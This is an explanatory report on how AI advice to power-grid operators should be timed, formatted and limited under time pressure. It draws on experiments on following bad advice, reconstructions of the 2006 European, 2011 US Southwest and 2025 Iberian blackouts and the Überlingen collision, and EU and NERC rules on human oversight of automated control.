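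The assistant can show its advice at once or wait until the operator has formed a view. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on volunteers recruited online, who played doctors treating sick aliens. In each puzzle, the volunteer used an alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules to work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70.

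In the main experiment, 316 volunteers worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. About half the volunteers had a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to change an answer, but they could go over the limit. "Bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that volunteers adopted.

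| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 0.66 | 86 | |
| Advice first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after own answer, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI, timer | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, when the advice appeared made no clear difference. With a timer, showing the advice first saved 14 seconds per puzzle, but people followed much more of the bad advice. Their scores hardly fell, presumably because most of the advice was good and they followed more of that too. If the AI had been worse, following it this readily would have lowered their scores more.

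Similar average scores can also hide a difference in risk. An imaginary alien given the wrong medicine loses one point, while opening the wrong coupler could black out a city. For line B, spending 14 seconds of a two-minute review to catch more bad advice seems reasonable, but a pilot with 15 to 35 seconds to avoid a collision can't spare that time.

Delaying the advice helps some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split the volunteers into those who followed more bad advice and those who followed less. On hard puzzles with a timer, the first group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second, while the other group did about equally well either way. People's tendency to follow bad advice was stable over the 20 minutes, but personality questions barely predicted it. A grid company could perhaps measure this tendency in training exercises and adjust the display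 for each operator.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked in alternating five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working against the timer, they stayed fast when it was gone. If operators do the same, they could carry habits from emergencies into quiet shifts, when they have time for a full review.

### Do professionals behave the same way?

The alien puzzles differ from control room work because everything a volunteer needed was on the screen and no volunteer had years of experience with the task. An expert operator may have a plan within seconds, before seeing even advice that is meant to be shown first.

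Trauma doctors are a closer comparison. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases based on injured children. Each case was a spoken report of about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI. In the others, a display summarised the findings during the report, and in half of all cases it also showed recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

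Clinicians made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI and about 65% of the time with the summary and recommendations. The summary alone did not clearly improve their accuracy. Neither display slowed them down.

The recommendations probably explain only part of the gain, because many came too late. In about half of the decisions, the clinician had chosen a first answer before hearing the results of the physical examination, much as Klein's model predicts. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on to the next case before it appeared. Only 16 answers changed from wrong to right afterwards.

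Once the clinicians had answered, a wrong recommendation led them to switch to a wrong answer in only two cases. Correct recommendations also had limited influence. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 51 cases and corrected it in 15.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first idea one meets, can explain why the volunteers' main problem was following bad advice while the clinicians' was ignoring good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with non-experts that fit this explanation, because time pressure kept people closer to whatever came first. In one, the AI's prediction came at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's advice.

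Other recent work supports this, at least when the advice comes early. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on ambulance services, cites research in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to look at the situation themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants in a pathology experiment moved towards an AI's estimate. Under time pressure, this measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant change. Some of the extra reliance may have been justified, since following good advice also raises the number.

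The volunteers' results therefore probably apply best to trainees and to faults the operator has never seen. One surgical resident in the trauma study said they might be more afraid to contradict the AI in a real case. With a familiar fault, an experienced operator is more likely to stick to an old plan when the assistant has found a better one.

### Does faster advice leave more time to think?

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* argues that an assistant that answers in under a second lets operators evaluate its advice without losing valuable time. The arithmetic is right, since if the answer for line B took one second to compute instead of 80, the operator would have 79 more seconds to review it.

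Operators may not use extra time even when they have it. In an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people decided faster once they had AI support, though those who believed more was at stake took longer. Slower decisions were associated with better resistance to wrong advice, but also with less use of correct advice. In the high-stakes group, the link between taking longer and resisting wrong advice almost disappeared. These links are correlations, and people may have taken longer over harder cases, but the results give little reason to expect that extra seconds alone will improve a review.

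The alien puzzles are weaker evidence on this point. People used 41 of their 60 seconds when the timer was running and the advice was on screen, but they had a reason to hurry because the task was to treat as many patients as possible.

Time pressure is a stronger argument for fast advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that people lean more on tools when they are short of time. It uses this effect to validate a new measure of reliance, by comparing programmers who have one hour for a task with others who have four. If slow computing leaves an operator only 20 seconds to review the advice, the operator can do little except accept or ignore it.

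One advantage of a slow answer is that the operator can form a plan while the computer works. On line B, computing takes 80 seconds, so the advice arrives after the operator's own judgement without any added delay. An instant answer would remove that pause. The assistant could restore some of it by showing the overload at once and holding back its recommendation for 30 seconds. The operator would still have 49 seconds more than with the slow assistant, and the computer could use the 30 seconds to test the plan against more failures. None of these studies tested such a delay on grid operators, and it would be a mistake when the window is only a minute long.

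### One plan, several plans or a warning

The form of the advice also affects how long it takes to review. The illustrative reading times below assume four words a second, with 60 words for a single plan, 100 for each of five options and 20 for a warning.

| What the operator sees | Reading time | Error it guards against | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan to accept or reject | 15 seconds | Running out of time while comparing | Accepting a bad plan |
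| Five options, with evidence for and against | 2 minutes | Settling for the first plausible plan | Overload, or no decision in time |
| A warning that the assistant may not cope | 5 seconds | Learning too late that no remedy is coming | False alarms, sudden faults |

Five options would use up all the review time on line B before the operator had checked any of them. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) came to a similar view after two sessions in which operators at TenneT, the Dutch grid company, thought aloud as they worked. They propose a single plan for real-time emergencies, a set of plans for problems later the same day, and families of plans for the next day, for which forecasts still disagree.

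In Koster and colleagues' design for emergencies, the operator also limits the search before it starts, for example to one region and less than five minutes of computing. Part of the review therefore happens before the search. An operator who knows about a crew in one substation can exclude that substation, and then never has to reject a plan that uses it. They have not yet tested whether this saves time. On line B, the search should probably start without waiting for the operator and apply any limits as they arrive.

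#### Several options: GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators a wider choice of switching plans for the next day. It covers a part of the Dutch grid with nine controllable substations, where operators can wait about an hour for an answer. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool* how it searches for good plans that differ from each other. Some keep the load on the lines low, while others need fewer switching operations or leave more couplers closed. The tool groups the plans by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group, which gives 20 to 30 plans a day.

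A table compares the plans hour by hour. For each plan, it shows the highest line load with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. That is 96 figures per plan, or 2,400 for 25 plans, but values past a warning threshold appear in yellow or red, which helps an operator skip most of the figures. At ten seconds per plan, a first look at 25 plans takes a little over four minutes, and studying three of them for five minutes each takes another 15. The total of about 19 minutes is manageable the evening before but far too long during an emergency.

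Viebahn and colleagues write that a new set of plans every day could overload operators, even with an evening available, because they have to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Computing a new set also took too long. The first version in use therefore tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The developers update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

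The shortlist makes new plans familiar, so operators can recognise them when they need them, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. The same approach might help in emergencies if operators practised the assistant's more surprising remedies in the simulator beforehand.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that showing operators evidence for and against several options will reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. That is plausible, but they measured neither, and in the trauma study, information without a recommendation brought no clear benefit. They also note that operators can't yet enter their own plan to compare with the tool's, and that the tool doesn't show how uncertain its results are. The first gap matters more for a quick review, because comparing the advice with one's own plan is a main part of that review. If the tool showed both plans side by side,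 the operator would only have to read the differences.

#### An early warning

An assistant can also warn the operator when it may not be able to cope. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 edition of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition that rewarded such warnings. Agents running a simulated grid could send a warning that named one of three areas. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a blackout, to give an operator time to study the problem properly. Warnings scored nothing if they came more than an hour ahead, or in the last ten minutes, when it was too late to act on them.

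An agent that warned constantly would be useless, so each agent had an "attention budget" that grew by 1.5 warnings a day, up to a maximum of three. Each warning reduced the budget by one. An agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a useful warning and gained 100 for a perfect warning.

The winning agent got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout and gave a useful warning before five of its eight failures. Only one of those five warnings earned full marks for naming the right area at the right time. The agent sent 0.63 warnings a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running. So about one warning in 16 came before a blackout, though some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with itself.

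Several of the missed warnings came only ten minutes before the end, often right after the simulated opponent had disconnected an important line. Line B is one such case. Nobody can warn of a lightning strike 35 minutes ahead, but an assistant could warn in advance that it has no remedy if line A fails.

A better assistant's failures may also be harder to warn about. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out and another is overloaded. Paired with an agent that did nothing, the rule gave a useful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios. With a capable agent it did so in only 10, because the agent solved many of the problems that set off the rule, and those warnings used up the warning budget. When the rule also looked ahead to the next line failure, the useful warnings rose to 21 with the inactive agent and 13 with the capable one. The failures that remain with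 a capable agent are complicated, and a simple rule doesn't detect them.

No human operator took part in the competition. The attention budget was only a number, and a warning counted as useful if it came at the right time, even if no one could have prevented the blackout. An operator who received 16 warnings for every blackout might start to ignore them. Taking each warning seriously would require about half an hour of study, which averages about 20 minutes a day at 0.63 warnings a day.

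## What happens when there is no time to calculate or to check?

An operator with two minutes to review a recommendation can at least look for an obvious mistake. Sometimes there isn't time even for that, and people act on an estimate or equipment acts without them. Investigators have reconstructed four such events, three large grid failures and a collision between two aircraft, almost second by second.

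| Event | Time to prevent it | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| European grid split, 2006 | 31 minutes | 17 seconds |
| US Southwest blackout, 2011 | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 10 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Überlingen air collision, 2002 | About 90 seconds | 36 seconds |

The times in the middle column start at the first moment when a good analysis or a working alarm could have changed the outcome. Choosing that moment is partly a matter of judgement.

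### Europe, 4 November 2006

That evening the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass. It had planned to do so at 1:00 the next morning, but the shipyard asked for an earlier time. E.ON told its neighbours, RWE and TenneT, only at 19:00. The companies had agreed to reduce power trading between Germany and the Netherlands for the original time, but it was now too late to do so for the new one.

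A load flow calculation at 21:29 showed no overload. E.ON's staff assumed, without calculating, that the grid would also survive the next failure once the line was open. They opened its two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. At 21:41 RWE warned them that another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, was close to its limit. Protection equipment would disconnect that line at 3,000 amperes at E.ON's end but at 2,100 at RWE's. E.ON said its operators did not know the lower figure, while RWE said it had told them.

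The flow kept rising, and at 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON's operators decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, which they expected to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes. They did not run a load-flow calculation or consult RWE. They closed the coupler at 22:10:11, and the line tripped two seconds later. According to simulations in the *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid companies, the switching had increased the current by 67 amperes. By 22:10:28 a cascade of overloads had split the European grid into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

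There was time to run a load flow calculation between RWE's call and the switching, even if an operator had taken a minute to enter the action. It would probably have shown the flow increasing. But UCTE does not count the switching as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. From 21:40 on, the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the Wehrendorf line past 2,100 amperes.

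An N-1 check would have found this in seconds, but E.ON had no program that ran one automatically. RWE's check found no problem because it left out failures inside E.ON's grid.

Fast advice would have been most useful just after 21:40. Redispatch took at least 15 minutes to arrange, so it had to start by 21:55 to take effect by 22:10. With eight minutes for review and coordination, as in the 20-minute example, the advice was needed by 21:47. At 22:08 an assistant could still have warned against closing the coupler, but saving the line would have required a different quick remedy.

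### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

At 15:27:39 a technician's mistake at an Arizona substation tripped a 500-kilovolt line. Its power shifted to weaker lines further north and to the main route into San Diego from the Los Angeles area. Eleven minutes later about 2.7 million customers had no electricity.

The first stage happened too fast for anyone to respond. The load on two transformers in California's Coachella Valley jumped to 130% of their normal rating. Their relays were set to trip at 127% and disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds. A third transformer, at Ramon, stayed connected nearly four minutes longer, but only because someone had set its relay to 207% instead of the intended 120%.

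The operators who could still have acted misjudged the timing. Arizona's grid company believed it could restore the line within minutes, but the voltages at the two ends had moved too far out of step to reconnect them. California's system operator saw that the route into San Diego was over its limit and assumed it had 30 minutes to fix it. It told power plants to start up, which would take them 10 to 20 minutes. Nobody was watching a separate automatic scheme that would cut San Diego off if the current on that route stayed above 8,000 amperes. The scheme operated at 15:38:21, and the area was blacked out 17 seconds later.

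FERC and NERC's joint inquiry (2012) found that, 44 minutes before the line tripped, a computer had calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other beyond its trip point. The operator was not looking at the display that showed this result, and the alarm made no sound. The local company had also planned to respond to such a loss only after it happened, by starting gas turbines. That takes about 10 minutes, but the company had four minutes after the two transformers tripped.

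It is unclear whether faster advice would have helped once the line was out. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. By the inquiry's figures, 8,000 amperes corresponds to 3,100 MW, so disconnecting those customers would have cut the current by roughly 620 amperes. That would have lowered it from about 8,700 amperes just before the separation to about 8,080, which is too close to the threshold to say whether San Diego would have stayed connected.

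An assistant would also have needed a better model than the companies had, since running the same model faster would have given the same wrong answer. Several companies left the Coachella Valley transformers out of their studies because one side of each transformer operated below 100 kilovolts.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with excessively high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators can lower it by connecting reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Power plants can absorb it too. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, so a plant that produced less also did less to hold the voltage down.

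In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of power oscillation, the second ending at 12:22. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The following account of the collapse comes from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

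| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as some plants reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, fails |

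Only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, so reactors that might have helped were still available. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. Even an instant recommendation would not have given them time to do this in the last 22 seconds.

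Better advice might have helped in the ten minutes after the second oscillation. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and an assistant could have tested how each measure to damp the oscillations would affect voltage. But the assistant would have needed data that the control room lacked. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid required.

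The pace of manual switching was another obstacle. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Control-room analysis tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, so an operator who switches faster than that is working from results for an earlier state of the grid. EPRI adds that the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and have an interest in drawing attention to how others ran the grid. The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, maintains that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

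### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In the air collision, unlike the blackouts, a computer found a good answer in time. Late one evening, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling the traffic at two workstations. The main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen were switched off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw an alarm about two minutes before the collision and tried to call him, but could not get through.

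German investigators later established the sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

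The aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's descent would probably have been enough if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and the rules the Tupolev's crew had learned did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. An earlier instruction from the controller would have prevented the conflict, but a faster TCAS advisory might only have made the two instructions contradict each other sooner. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the onboard system even when a controller says the opposite.

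A control room with an AI assistant could face the same problem if a neighbouring company, an automatic scheme and the assistant all respond to one overload. Someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

### Equipment that acts without asking

Grid companies already leave the fastest decisions to machines. The simplest of these machines are protective relays, which save an overloaded line or transformer from damage but may shift the overload to the rest of the grid.

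Other devices protect the grid as a whole. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. Relays in substations measure this locally and, starting at around 49 hertz, disconnect customers in steps. They need no communication with a control room and no model of the grid. In 2006 the western part of Europe suddenly lacked about 9,000 MW, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Automatic equipment cut off most of the 17,000 MW of demand that was lost there. That total was much higher than the original shortfall because another 10,900 MW of generation tripped. The frequency returned to normal in about 20 minutes, and UCTE credits these automatic measures with helping to prevent a blackout across Europe.

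In Spain and Portugal, the same kind of equipment worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, and the problem was high voltage. EPRI notes that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse because the lines then carry less power.

A remedial action scheme is more specific: once armed, it waits for one particular failure and then carries out a response chosen in advance. For line B, a scheme could reduce generation in the north as soon as line A trips, while reserves in the south make up the difference. The right amount depends on how much power A is carrying:

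| Flow on A | Flow on B after A trips | Generation to shift |
|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 1,360 MW | 320 MW |
| 700 MW | 1,280 MW | 160 MW |
| 500 MW | 1,200 MW | None |

An assistant could recalculate that amount every five minutes. The action takes a fraction of a second, but the calculation that determines it could take several minutes and still leave an operator time to review the setting before the fault. This may therefore be the most practical use of AI when there are only a few seconds to respond.

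The 2011 blackout shows how such schemes can go wrong. One of them protected a transformer near El Centro, in southern California. When too much power flowed towards it, the scheme disconnected 432 MW of power plants in Mexico, which pushed the current on the route into San Diego from about 8,400 to 9,500 amperes. Four seconds later it also opened the line to the transformer. In the inquiry's simulation, opening only the line would have reduced the current to about 7,730 amperes, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The scheme did what its designers intended, but nobody had studied it together with the one that cut San Diego off.

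### Margins that buy time

A company can also make the window longer by limiting the flow before a fault, as with line B, or by changing its relay settings. FERC and NERC recommend that transformer relays allow at least 150% of the nameplate rating or 115% of the highest emergency rating, whichever is higher. The Coachella Valley transformers reached 130% of their normal rating. If their nameplate and normal ratings were the same, relays that followed the guideline would not have tripped them within 40 seconds.

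The operators would then have had minutes rather than seconds to act before the transformers became dangerously hot. The risk of damage would have been greater, though, if no one reduced the load. Extra time is also of little use without a remedy that fits into it. Ramon's mistaken setting of 207%, for example, allowed four minutes, which was still too short to start a turbine.

Prevention would have been more certain. In the inquiry's simulation, producing 600 MW more near San Diego and 600 MW less in Arizona before the fault would have kept the transformers at about 111%. This would have required someone to know about the danger in advance and pay for more expensive power.

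Spain's grid had very little voltage margin. Its rules allowed 435 kilovolts at times on lines where most of Europe allows only 420, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. If the voltage rises by 10 kilovolts a minute, a grid that starts at 420 reaches 435 in 90 seconds, and one that starts at 435 may have no time before plants begin to disconnect. Ninety seconds is plenty of time for an automatic switch but short for a person who has to choose and connect a reactor.

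### When no advice arrives

Sometimes the assistant will have no answer when it reaches its time limit. The operator then needs a default action, chosen and tested beforehand. A reliability coordinator that declares an emergency when a study takes too long is already using such a default.

On line B's schedule, the assistant must finish within 3 minutes and 20 seconds of the fault, and switching must start two minutes later. If the assistant has no checked remedy at 3:20, it should clearly show that it has none and display the default. The operator can use the two minutes set aside for review to prepare the default. If the assistant kept searching until 5:20, the operator would have to act on an unchecked plan or improvise, as E.ON's operators did.

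The default will often be worse than what a good search would find. For line B it might be to disconnect 320 MW of customers for half an hour, a certain loss of 160 megawatt-hours. The alternative is to try a promising action that nobody has checked. If C is the loss from the default, L the loss if the unchecked action fails and q the chance that it fails, the unchecked action is better only when

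q × L < C, so q < C / L

If failure leads to a blackout of 10,000 megawatt-hours, q has to be below 160 / 10,000, or 1.6%, which is a demanding standard. On one grid in tests by Westerbeck and colleagues, 83% of the candidates failed the AC check, though most of those failures would not have caused a blackout.

Being able to undo an action helps only if the operator can do so before its consequences arrive. A closed coupler can be opened again, but at Landesbergen the line tripped two seconds after the coupler closed, long before anyone could have opened it.

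Doing nothing is also a default, and sometimes a good one, for instance when a line is slightly above its limit and the wind is dropping. In Spain it would have been a poor choice during the last minute, because the rise in voltage was already causing further rises.

### Should an AI be allowed to act alone?

The argument for using a trained policy in grid emergencies starts with speed. The Iberian grid went from its first large disconnection to losing synchronism in 22 seconds, and if a response has to wait for a person's approval, it will come too late. Fixed schemes act fast enough, but only in situations their designers expected. A trained policy might recognise a wider range of situations and adjust its response. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a US research project that has pursued this idea, High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC).

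The official response to the Iberian blackout supports faster automation, though not necessarily AI. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel wants grid companies to control reactors automatically. Enlit describes the recommendation more cautiously, as a call to analyse the matter in detail and consider a common European approach. A reactor that connects itself when the voltage passes a threshold does not need a neural network. The case for AI is stronger when the right response depends on the state of the whole grid, but AI's mistakes are also hardest to foresee in those situations.

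Many people who work in or with control rooms oppose handing over the decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include staff of the French and Dutch grid companies and the Swiss railway, want AI to enhance human decisions rather than replace them. Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control-room experience, say operators have traditionally been hesitant about automation and list the ability to take manual control as a condition for accepting any new tool. But they consider repetitive, routine tasks good candidates for at least partial automation, with monitoring.

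Manual control is a weak safeguard when everything is over in 22 seconds. Operators have better reasons to be cautious about trained policies, which are much harder to test than the 2011 schemes and could interact in even more ways when several of them control neighbouring grids. The 2011 schemes were simple enough to test completely, and they still combined in a way that nobody had studied.

False alarms are a further problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an AI checks the grid once a second and a real emergency of the kind it handles comes once in ten years. It makes about 315 million decisions per emergency. For false alarms to be less frequent than correct actions, the AI's error rate must be below 1 in 315 million. Few tests are long enough to demonstrate such a low rate. A company can reduce the risk by letting the AI act only after an independent signal, such as a relay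 confirming that a line has tripped.

Setting limits in advance would address some of these objections. A company could let an AI choose only from actions that engineers have already tested, cap the number of megawatts it may move, and block it from acting again until someone has looked at the result. Operators would arm or disarm it at the start of a shift. But these limits also make the AI less useful in new kinds of emergency.

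How much freedom an automatic system should have therefore depends on how much time there is to act and how much harm a mistake would do. Connecting a reactor within seconds is a reasonable task for an automatic controller, whether or not it uses AI. Splitting substations to relieve a line like B is a poor task for one, because the operator has minutes to decide, a wrong choice can start a cascade, and a person may know about a repair crew that is missing from the model.

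### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running the electricity supply. An assistant that only recommends actions falls into this class if its failure would endanger people or property, and companies may disagree about whether it would. A system that switches lines by itself in an emergency would be much harder to exclude from this class.

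Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in critical infrastructure. Aviation and railway equipment largely follows separate safety laws.

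The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. An emergency controller that acts within a second could probably comply if operators can understand its settings, monitor it and switch it off beforehand. A stop button alone would be a formality because no one could press it in time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider the Act and similar frameworks too general for critical systems and call for more specific rules.

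In North America, NERC's binding standards affect AI in real-time operation mainly through the duties they give people. Companies must staff their real-time desks with certified operators, and NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. Under these rules, an AI assistant can recommend an action, but the operator remains responsible for giving the command.

An AI that switched equipment by itself would come closer to a remedial action scheme, which NERC defines as one that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action. The reliability coordinator has to review such a scheme before it goes into service, and planners have to evaluate it again at least every five years. A trained policy fits this definition poorly if it is meant to handle conditions that nobody determined in advance. If its developer retrained it every month, it would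 change about 60 times between evaluations five years apart.
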